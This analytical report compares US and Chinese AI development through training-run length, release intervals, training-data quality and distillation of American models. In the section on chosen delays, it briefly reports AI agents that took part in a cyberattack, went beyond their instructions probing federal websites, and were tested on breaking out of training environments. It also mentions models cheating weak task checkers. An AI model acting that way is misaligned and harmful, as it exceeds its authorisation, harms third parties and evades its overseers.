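A training run of 10^27 FLOP would be twice the size of the largest run that Clancy and Naugle list for 2025. NVIDIA rates the B300 at 5×10^15 8-bit operations a second. At 30 per cent utilisation, each chip does 1.5×10^15 useful operations a second, so 35,000 chips would finish the run in about 19 million seconds, or 220 days, and 350,000 chips would finish it in 22 days. On Pilz and Khan's projection, 35,000 chips is about a quarter of what an average top-five developer in China will have at the end of 2026, and 350,000 is about a quarter of what one in the United States will have.

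The estimate depends on which of the chip's speed ratings an analyst uses. NVIDIA also lists 10×10^15 operations a second for the B300, but that speed applies only when many of the model's numbers are zero in a pattern that the chip can skip. An analyst who used it by mistake would get 110 days instead of 220. NVIDIA's specification for a server with eight B300s seems to imply about 4.5×10^15 operations a second per chip without that shortcut, which would make the run 245 days long. If the developer needed 16-bit precision, which runs at half the 8-bit speed, the run would take more than 14 months.

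Utilisation is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 per cent for the main training runs of MiniMax and Z.ai, because the H800 chips the companies probably used have slower memory and links than the H100. In the example with 35,000 chips, that range gives 189 to 441 days.

The formula works well when all the inputs are known. Clancy and Naugle tested their version on models from 2024 onwards whose size, chips and training time were on record. Their calculated times ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported ones, with a median of 0.96. But for the most advanced models, outsiders usually have to guess several inputs. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 ranges from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Multiplying chips by days gives 3.6 million chip-days using the low estimates and 16.5 million using the high ones, although both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

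No developer gives all its chips to one run, so it would also be a mistake to divide the size of a run by all the chips a company has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about half its compute that year went to research and development and the rest to serving customers. If final runs took a tenth of the research half, as they did in 2024, they used about 5 per cent of the company's compute on average. Epoch also estimates that a laboratory with a million H100 equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once.

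### A short run can mean several things

Suppose a company announces that it trained its new model in 73 days, when outsiders had expected 220. At least three explanations fit.

| Change to the 220-day run | New run time | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| 105,000 chips instead of 35,000 | 73 days | More chips |
| 4-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, at the same utilisation | 73 days | Better engineering |
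| A third as many operations | 73 days | A smaller model, or less training data |
| Utilisation of 45 per cent instead of 30 | 147 days | Better engineering |

More chips and better engineering are both signs of strength, but they affect a rivalry between countries differently. Export controls can limit the number of chips, while engineering methods can spread when staff change jobs or publish papers. A smaller training run may mean that a developer is short of chips, but it can also be a choice, so the final run alone can give a misleading picture of a developer's resources. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks that market pressure probably led OpenAI to release GPT-5 without spending the extra time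 and compute on a larger run.

The growth of reinforcement learning makes training time even harder to interpret. The model spends much of this stage producing answers, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. At 10 per cent, 35,000 B300s would need 66 days for 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning. That is a tenth of the operations in the 220-day run but almost a third of the time. A company that moves effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning could therefore report fewer total operations and a longer run on the same chips.

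### Why longer runs have accompanied better models

If short runs were a sign of leadership, the best developers' runs should have become shorter as their models improved. The opposite happened. Clancy and Naugle calculated the training times of models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, with these results:

| Year | Models with a known time | Shortest | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
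| 2023 | 41 | 1 hour | 347 hours | 944 hours | 6,528 hours |
| 2024 | 12 | 14 hours | 612 hours | 897 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 2025 | 13 | 48 hours | 1,572 hours | 1,715 hours | 3,240 hours |

The median training time rose from about two weeks to more than nine. But the samples are small, and the database includes many models that were never near the frontier. Clancy and Naugle used it because Epoch's list of frontier models has at most ten entries a year, often with the relevant fields blank. They call their findings "extremely preliminary". The number of models with a known training time fell by more than two-thirds between 2023 and 2025, so part of the rise could come from a change in which developers disclose it. The mean fell slightly in 2024, and the longest run in the table dates from 2023.

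Epoch AI has a narrower sample that is better for this purpose. It contains 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out and have an estimated training time. Their training runs grew longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate their length doubles in two years, whereas Clancy and Naugle's median rose 4.5-fold. Epoch estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. More and faster chips presumably account for most of the rest.

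Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts early commits itself to the chips and methods available then. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*. A run of length *T* that ends on the deadline must start *T* earlier, with chips and methods only e^(−*gT*) times as good as those available at the deadline. The result is therefore proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*.

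Epoch assumes that each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold and chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. Together, these give an improvement of about 4.05 times a year. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.4, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. A longer run would lose to a rival's run that started later with better algorithms and chips.

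This limit gets shorter as progress speeds up. In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 14 to 15 months. Epoch's newer estimate ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The calculation gives about 12 months if algorithms improve twofold a year, and less than six if they improve sixfold. It also assumes that developers can't change their choice of chips, although Epoch now believes that they can add new chips during a run with enough engineering effort. Epoch's central estimate is that frontier runs will reach the limit in May 2027, but the interval starts in August 2025, so they may have reached it already.

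The limit matters for comparing countries because it restricts how far a developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips needs ten times as long to match the rival's run. With a limit of 8.6 months, or about 260 days, it can match only runs that take the rival up to 26 days. A run that takes the rival 90 days would take it 900, and the model would be obsolete by then. The developer with fewer chips then has to put a larger share of them into one run, accept a smaller run, or find a more efficient method. Once the leaders' runs also reach the limit, they can make those runs larger only with more chips or better engineering, so differences in chip supply should matter more than when everyone could still train for longer.

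### Experiments completed per month

Most of a developer's research compute goes to exploration, and the speed of that exploration may be a better guide to its next model than the length of the final run. Cutting a month from the final run brings one release forward by a month. An experiment that finds a way to halve the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and the developer can use the method again in every later model.

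Researchers also often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and the run-time formula gives the waiting time. If an experiment takes 10^24 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation, a team with 1,000 B300s waits 11.6 days for the result and can complete two in a month, one after the other. A team with 10,000 waits 28 hours and can complete about 25. The larger team could also use its chips to test ten ideas at a time, which is less useful when the ideas depend on each other but safer when most of them will fail.

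No company publishes how many experiments it runs, so the closest substitute is its spending on research compute, excluding final training runs. Denain and Wu's figures allow a rough comparison.

| Company | Period | Final runs | Other research compute | Other research compute per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $480 million | $4.5 billion | $377 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $27 million | $189 million | $16 million |
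| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $32 million | $109 million | $9 million |

OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai on final training runs, but 41 and 24 times as much on everything else. Outsiders can estimate the spending on final runs most easily, but comparing only those runs understates how much more exploration the American company could afford. The periods don't match exactly. OpenAI's budget was growing fast, so figures for the same months would show a wider gap.

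These amounts cover synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. They are also in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer useful operations than one spent on a final run. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle while researchers fix errors, restart failed jobs or wait between tests.

Spending 24 times as much doesn't produce 24 times as many good ideas either. A company at the frontier has to try many directions that turn out to be useless, while a company behind it can learn which ones worked from papers, rumours and the behaviour of the finished model. If followers save a lot this way, they should be able to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, with more than twice OpenAI's share, but Z.ai barely does. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter. They expect to learn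 more if OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public and have to publish accounts.

Epoch AI observes that even a company that understood a rival's new methods on the day of release would need to train its own model, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving. In practice it would also need time to get the methods working. A follower that relies on copying will therefore struggle to get its lag below the length of one training run, however good its engineers are.

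### Release intervals at Moonshot and Z.ai

Release dates are public, so the interval between them is the easiest of the three measures to collect. In late November 2026, this interval became part of the argument over export controls. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Business Times article carrying a Reuters report, cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing power. The new American rule on remote access could cause that loss, though officials may still grant licences.

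If the interval doubled, that would be a clue to how much Moonshot depends on rented compute. If the company put the same total compute into each model but took twice as long, it must have lost half its supply. Reuters did not report what share of Moonshot's chips is abroad, and the company could respond by training smaller models on the old schedule. The forecast also comes from unnamed people. Moonshot's staff and investors might gain from convincing Washington that the rule is too harsh, or from preparing customers for a delay.

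Longer intervals between releases would increase a developer's average capability lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last, because the developer's best model stays the same between releases while the frontier advances. Suppose a new Moonshot model is five months behind at release, as Kimi K3 roughly was on a broad mix of tests. With six months between releases, the lag grows from five months to 11 before the next model arrives, and averages eight. With 12 months between releases, it reaches 17 and averages 11. China as a whole would fall behind by less, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

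The result depends on which releases count as major. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, K2.6 in April 2026 and K3 in July. In October it released an upgraded Kimi with stronger coding, financial research and 3D design, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). These four releases came about five, three and three months apart, so a six-month interval must leave some of them out. An analyst can make releases appear to speed up or slow down by choosing whether to count every update or only new generations.

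Z.ai is a better example of how regular releases can conceal a delay. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but late that month Reuters reported that it was behind schedule. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, about three months after GLM-5.3, which had followed GLM-5.2 by about two months, so the release dates alone showed no delay. But GLM-5.4 reuses an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GLM-5.5 is designed to have roughly three trillion. If both use the same proportion of their parameters for each token, the larger model needs four times as many operations per token of training data. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. This may be true, but the company had an obvious reason to say so while its flagship was late.

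Chips were only part of the reason for the delay. One of Reuters' sources also blamed the increasingly effective safeguards against distillation that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source thought American restrictions on computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has run into the same safeguards and, Reuters reported, has begun distilling Google and Meta models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A late release can result from a shortage of training material as well as compute. The run-time formula can't distinguish the two because it leaves out the time spent collecting data.

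### Delays that a developer chooses

OpenAI also fell behind its own plans in 2026, for different reasons. In July, its AI agents were involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped runs on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller tests, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

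A second halt followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models and expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. The article dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The halt was hard to date from outside at the time, even though it was widely reported and OpenAI announces its halts.

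On 28 September OpenAI said it would also hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

A company with a disappointing model might cite safety to save face, so the explanation needs outside support, and OpenAI's has some. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index on 16 September with a score of 166, less than two weeks before OpenAI shelved its successor. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI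 had not confirmed this, but it suggests that the safety problem was more than an excuse. In November the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had cancelled a launch and interrupted training twice, which an observer could have mistaken for signs of a shortage of chips or ideas. The interruptions delayed OpenAI's work, but probably not by enough to change which country was ahead. The two-week pause and the September halt lasted 25 days in total. If they delayed OpenAI's next model by exactly that long and no Chinese developer lost any time, the American lead would shrink by the same amount, or not at all if another American company had an equally good model. The total delay was probably longer, because the largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August and many other tasks had to wait for safer computer systems.

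OpenAI's new safeguards will also slow its later cycles. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity being monitored, which reduces that activity by about a sixth on a fixed number of chips. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved this training to offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. Chinese developers also take safety measures. Moonshot deliberately limited its October model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, although China Daily does not report whether this delayed the release.

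The cause of a delay matters most for predicting the next one. OpenAI's managers could restart training as soon as they were satisfied with the safeguards, and after the September pause they did so within two weeks. Moonshot's managers can't get more chips just by deciding to, so if the company loses its overseas compute, its releases will stay slow until it finds another supplier or learns to train with less.

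## Can the quality of training data be compared between countries?

A developer with better training data can train a model to the same score with fewer chips, so good data could partly offset a chip shortage. The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its value, because a model would learn less from a trillion words of spam than from a much smaller set of textbooks.

Researchers measure a dataset's quality by its effect on training. They train the same model on two datasets and compare how much compute it takes to reach the same score. Suppose it takes 10^24 FLOP with the first dataset and 2.5×10^24 with the second. The first dataset then has a "compute multiplier" of 2.5 relative to the second, so a developer using it could match a rival that had the second dataset and 2.5 times as much compute. In practice, researchers train models of several sizes on each dataset, plot score against compute,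 and measure the horizontal distance between the two curves.

### What controlled comparisons have found

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites an Nvidia comparison of models with eight billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 5×10^22 FLOP. Models trained on Nvidia's own dataset, Nemotron-CC, averaged 3 points more on ten tests than those trained on DCLM, and 7 points more than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. All three datasets draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, so the gaps come mainly from how each team filtered and rewrote similar raw material.

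Other choices can have almost as large an effect. In the November study, a standard model trained on the same data with the same budget, but with a tuned learning rate, scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's version. The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each step. If tuning alone can make that much difference, we can't tell whose data is better from the scores of two companies' finished models.

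*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) expresses the gaps as compute multipliers. Researchers, several of them then at Apple, trained more than 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP each. They selected web documents that resembled practice questions from standard benchmarks. Reaching the same performance would take 2.1 times as much compute with DCLM's filtered text and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered text, which implies that DCLM's own filter reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2.

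The same experiments showed that no dataset is best for every purpose. Choosing documents to suit the standard tests raised scores on those tests but somewhat weakened the models' broader abilities. The best filter also depended on the size of the run. At 10^20 FLOP, training on the top 3 per cent of the text worked best, but the researchers expect the top 30 per cent to work best at 10^23. The largest run on Clancy and Naugle's list for 2025 used about 50,000 times as much compute as the largest in this study, so the multipliers may not hold for frontier models.

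A dataset's value also depends on how a developer uses it. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes models that could look up passages from their training data while answering questions. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, this helped about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute.

Researchers have compared many more datasets in this way. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) applies one training procedure to nine collections of text, and the earlier DataDecide project compared 25, using models of up to a billion parameters. Researchers could run these comparisons because the datasets are public. Frontier developers in the United States and China keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't compare the two countries' data in the same way.

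### What each country has

Frontier developers combine several kinds of data, and the two countries differ more in some kinds than in others.

| Kind of data | United States | China | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | Public archives | The same public archives | The filters |
| Code | Public code, plus private code at software companies | Public code, plus private code at technology companies | How much private code goes into training |
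| Licensed books and news | Some announced deals with publishers | Few public details | Amounts of text and their effect |
| Expert-written examples | A large specialist industry | A smaller industry | What each developer has bought |
| Tasks with automatic checking | Specialist suppliers and in-house teams | Mostly in-house teams | Number, variety and reliability |
| Synthetic data | The strongest models and the most compute to run them | Domestic models and the outputs of American ones | Quantity and quality |
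| Records of use | Chatbots, coding tools, search and phones | Chatbots, video apps and phones | Which records go into training |

The clearest difference is in expert-written examples. American companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor pay specialists in fields like mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says these companies earn billions of dollars. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's equivalent industry as relatively underdeveloped, both in expert data and in the automatically checked tasks used in reinforcement learning.

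China may have the experts even though its industry is small. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, thinks China has plenty of experts and that its developers copy from models because hiring people is slower and more expensive. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that Chinese suppliers will meet the demand if it appears, because the business is easy to enter. American expert data can also be stolen. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that hackers had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, much of it probably usable for training. Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

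Counting automatically checked tasks would not settle the comparison either, because a large set of similar puzzles teaches a model little, and a model can learn to cheat a weak checker instead of solving the problem. According to Beren, variety and resistance to such cheating are among the real bottlenecks. Outsiders would have to inspect the tasks to judge either one.

Synthetic data is harder to separate from compute. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day. Lambert's team used millions of GPU hours to produce it for their open model, Olmo 3. American developers have more chips and stronger models for producing synthetic data, so part of any American advantage in data comes from an advantage in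 compute.

### Do a large population and weak privacy rules help?

A frontier model's ability to program or reason depends more on text, code and worked solutions than on the payment records, travel records, photographs and videos that a large population generates in huge numbers. Those are useful for recommending videos or recognising faces. People who credit China with a data advantage usually point to its 1.4 billion people and weak privacy rules. India has more people than China and no model near the frontier, although it is also short of chips.

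The argument that looser privacy rules give China an advantage in training data is weaker than it sounds. China has had a national law on personal information since 2021, while the United States has no comprehensive federal one. The Chinese state has wide access to personal data, but companies that train models do not automatically get the records it holds.

Comparing Chinese companies is a rough way to test how much consumer data matters. Interconnected considers Xiaomi's data on how people use its devices and ByteDance's video data at least as good as Apple's or Google's. If such data were decisive, Xiaomi and ByteDance should be far ahead of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no comparable consumer business. But Moonshot and Z.ai made two of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. This comparison is limited because ByteDance and Xiaomi may use little of their data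 for training.

Anthropic, which wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, counts "plenty of data" among China's strengths in *2028* (2026). This concession does little to weaken its case for those limits, because chips matter more if China already has enough data. Having "plenty of data" also does not mean having more or better data than the United States.

### Is the shortage of Chinese text a handicap?

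The web contains much less Chinese text than English, which could put Chinese developers at a disadvantage if they trained only on Chinese. One pool of text researchers built from Common Crawl holds 24 trillion tokens, many of them near-duplicates. The best 30 per cent, the share that suits a training run of 10^23 FLOP, is 7.2 trillion tokens. A developer limited to a tenth of the pool would have only 2.4 trillion tokens in total, and would have to repeat text or accept lower quality.

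But Chinese developers can also train on English text and translate data, and code is much the same in both countries. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

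Test results don't suggest a language problem either. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on science questions, where knowledge from English-language textbooks and papers should help most. It trailed badly only in hacking, rewriting programs and visual puzzles, and more Chinese text would help little with these. A shortage of good Chinese text might still limit what a model knows about China, but American developers would have the same problem.

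### What distillation can transfer

Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015, training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigned to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal enough of these probabilities for this method to work, so developers now collect the models' written answers and train on those. Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its larger Gemini models into faster Flash versions.

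CNAS describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The stronger model can write new examples, supply step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to copy, clean existing data, or grade the weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that developers can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

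Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1, and Epoch AI compared the results.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
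| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The seven-billion-parameter model scored within five points of its teacher on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA Diamond. The MATH score alone would overstate how much it had learned.

Distillation doesn't give the copier the teacher's weights, so it can't reproduce the whole model. It also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distilled examples mainly help at the start of post-training, especially when a developer enters a field where it has little data. Developers then do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement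 learning grows.

Distilled examples are useful at that early stage but not essential. Beren notes that in its R1 paper, DeepSeek also trained a reasoning model from a base model using only reinforcement learning. This worked, though it was less efficient and the resulting model was rougher. A developer that loses access to American models could therefore keep making progress, but less efficiently.

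### The accusations of 2026

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, though Google did not name the companies. The White House made similar accusations in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

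On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' strongest claim, that distillation forms "the core" of the companies' strategy. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

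Anthropic also published new counts in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the totals. They cover periods of different lengths, so a daily average is easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
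| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from another Washington policy group, warns that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's earlier counts, and the same caution applies to these. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, but outsiders can't check how it linked accounts to companies or separated distillation from ordinary use. Anthropic also competes with these companies and wants the US government to act against them. Its counts could also be too low, since it may not see requests that reach Claude through another company's cloud service.

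Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. A US official told Reuters that, in private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its researchers' use of OpenAI's models.

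The ministry is right that the technique is common. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model. The main difference is that Moonshot lets others learn from its open model, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but distillation itself is not illegal.

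### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told senators in April that public information did not show how much distillation had contributed, but that it was unlikely to be the main reason.

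The volume of data gives a partial answer. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Anthropic's February figures represented 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve post-training meaningfully. CNAS argued that even a third of this would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 "by orders of magnitude". Epoch put that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, so a third would be only eight to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's actual share was also far smaller than a third. Its 150,000 exchanges would come to at most 3.8 billion tokens, which Lambert considered too few to make much difference to its next model.

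The September figures give more reason to take distillation seriously. Under the same assumption about length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, more than any model in Nvidia's comparison was trained on. The real exchanges may have been shorter, and much of the text may be repetitive or useless for training. But collection on this scale looks like a regular part of development.

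Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other methods, so the gain from distillation alone was probably smaller. Epoch guessed, with little confidence, that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it. If distillation made compute go three times as far, for example, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could do as well as one with three-tenths that didn't use distillation.

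The timing only partly fits the agencies' account. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", when some of the narrowing had presumably already happened, and the gap then grew while the alleged campaigns continued. However, the three-point gap in January 2025 was due to R1, the model that OpenAI said had copied its reasoning.

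The kinds of tests on which Chinese models do well don't settle the question either. The models may do better at science and programming than at abstract reasoning because those skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into skills that customers want. A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and analysts don't have the data.

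In October Anthropic reported early results suggesting that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. If Chinese development depends mainly on distillation, the Chinese lag should grow over the next few model generations. The delay to GLM-5.5, which a source partly blamed on such safeguards, is some evidence of this. But the US government also restricted rented chips in November, so a longer lag could come from either change. Chinese developers can still learn from open models, including each other's.

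Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a lot of money and time, especially those without a large technology company behind them. The public evidence doesn't show that it explains most of their progress. Like efficient model designs, it is one of several ways to get more from limited compute.

### Which proxies are least bad?

No outside observer can reliably rank the two countries on data as a whole. The United States probably leads in expert-written examples and synthetic data, and both countries draw on much the same web text and public code. There isn't enough public evidence to say which country leads in records of use.

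Spending on data is one proxy for its quality. The revenue of companies such as Mercor gives some idea of how much expert work developers are buying, and future stock market listings may reveal more. But specialists' hourly rates differ between the two countries. Distilled data can also be very cheap, so a low data budget may mean that a developer is getting its data from someone else's model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the American agencies' argument that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained by distillation.

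Researchers could run a controlled comparison of datasets that developers in each country have released, and calculate a compute multiplier from the results. This is the most rigorous method available, but it covers only the data developers are willing to release, which is unlikely to be their best.

Scores on private tests, broken down by field, are probably the most useful proxy for the quality of the data that developers keep secret. If a country's models are consistently weak at long programming tasks that their developers could not have trained on, the developers may lack good examples of that work. But a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning could cause the same weakness, so the scores are better for identifying what to investigate than for ranking countries.

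## Why do models look months apart when computing power looks years apart?

Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency credits the United States with roughly seven times China's computing power and with models six to nine months ahead. Both figures are close to other published estimates, but they are hard to reconcile. Dividing the natural logarithm of the ratio by that of the leader's yearly growth turns a gap in compute into time:

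lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth)

Epoch AI found that the world's stock of computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold gap in computing power equals about 20 months of growth, and Pilz and Khan's tenfold gap equals about 23. Yet Chinese models have trailed in tests by an average of only seven months since 2023. If computing power alone set the lag, seven months would correspond to a gap of only 2 to 1.

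### Changing the inputs

Other plausible inputs do not remove the conflict. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold for yearly growth, which makes the tenfold gap equal to a lag of 20 to 28 months. At the slower 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI found in recent quarterly sales, the lag would be 30 months. Pilz and Khan's interval for the ratio, 6 to 18, gives 18 to 29 months. Even Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between single laboratories gives 13 months.

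This lag is backward-looking, so it depends on the leader's growth rate, not the follower's. A forward-looking lag, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, depends on the follower's growth rate. If Chinese developers' compute only doubled each year, they would need 40 months to multiply it by ten.

A country's stock of chips is also only an indirect measure of the compute used to train its models. Epoch AI's estimates for individual training runs allow a more direct comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4.2×10^24 FLOP. GPT-5, which OpenAI released three months earlier, took about 6.6×10^25, or 16 times as much, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the compute used for frontier training runs at four- to fivefold a year, so this gap equals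 20 to 24 months of growth. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Kimi K2 Thinking was level with American models that were about seven months old.

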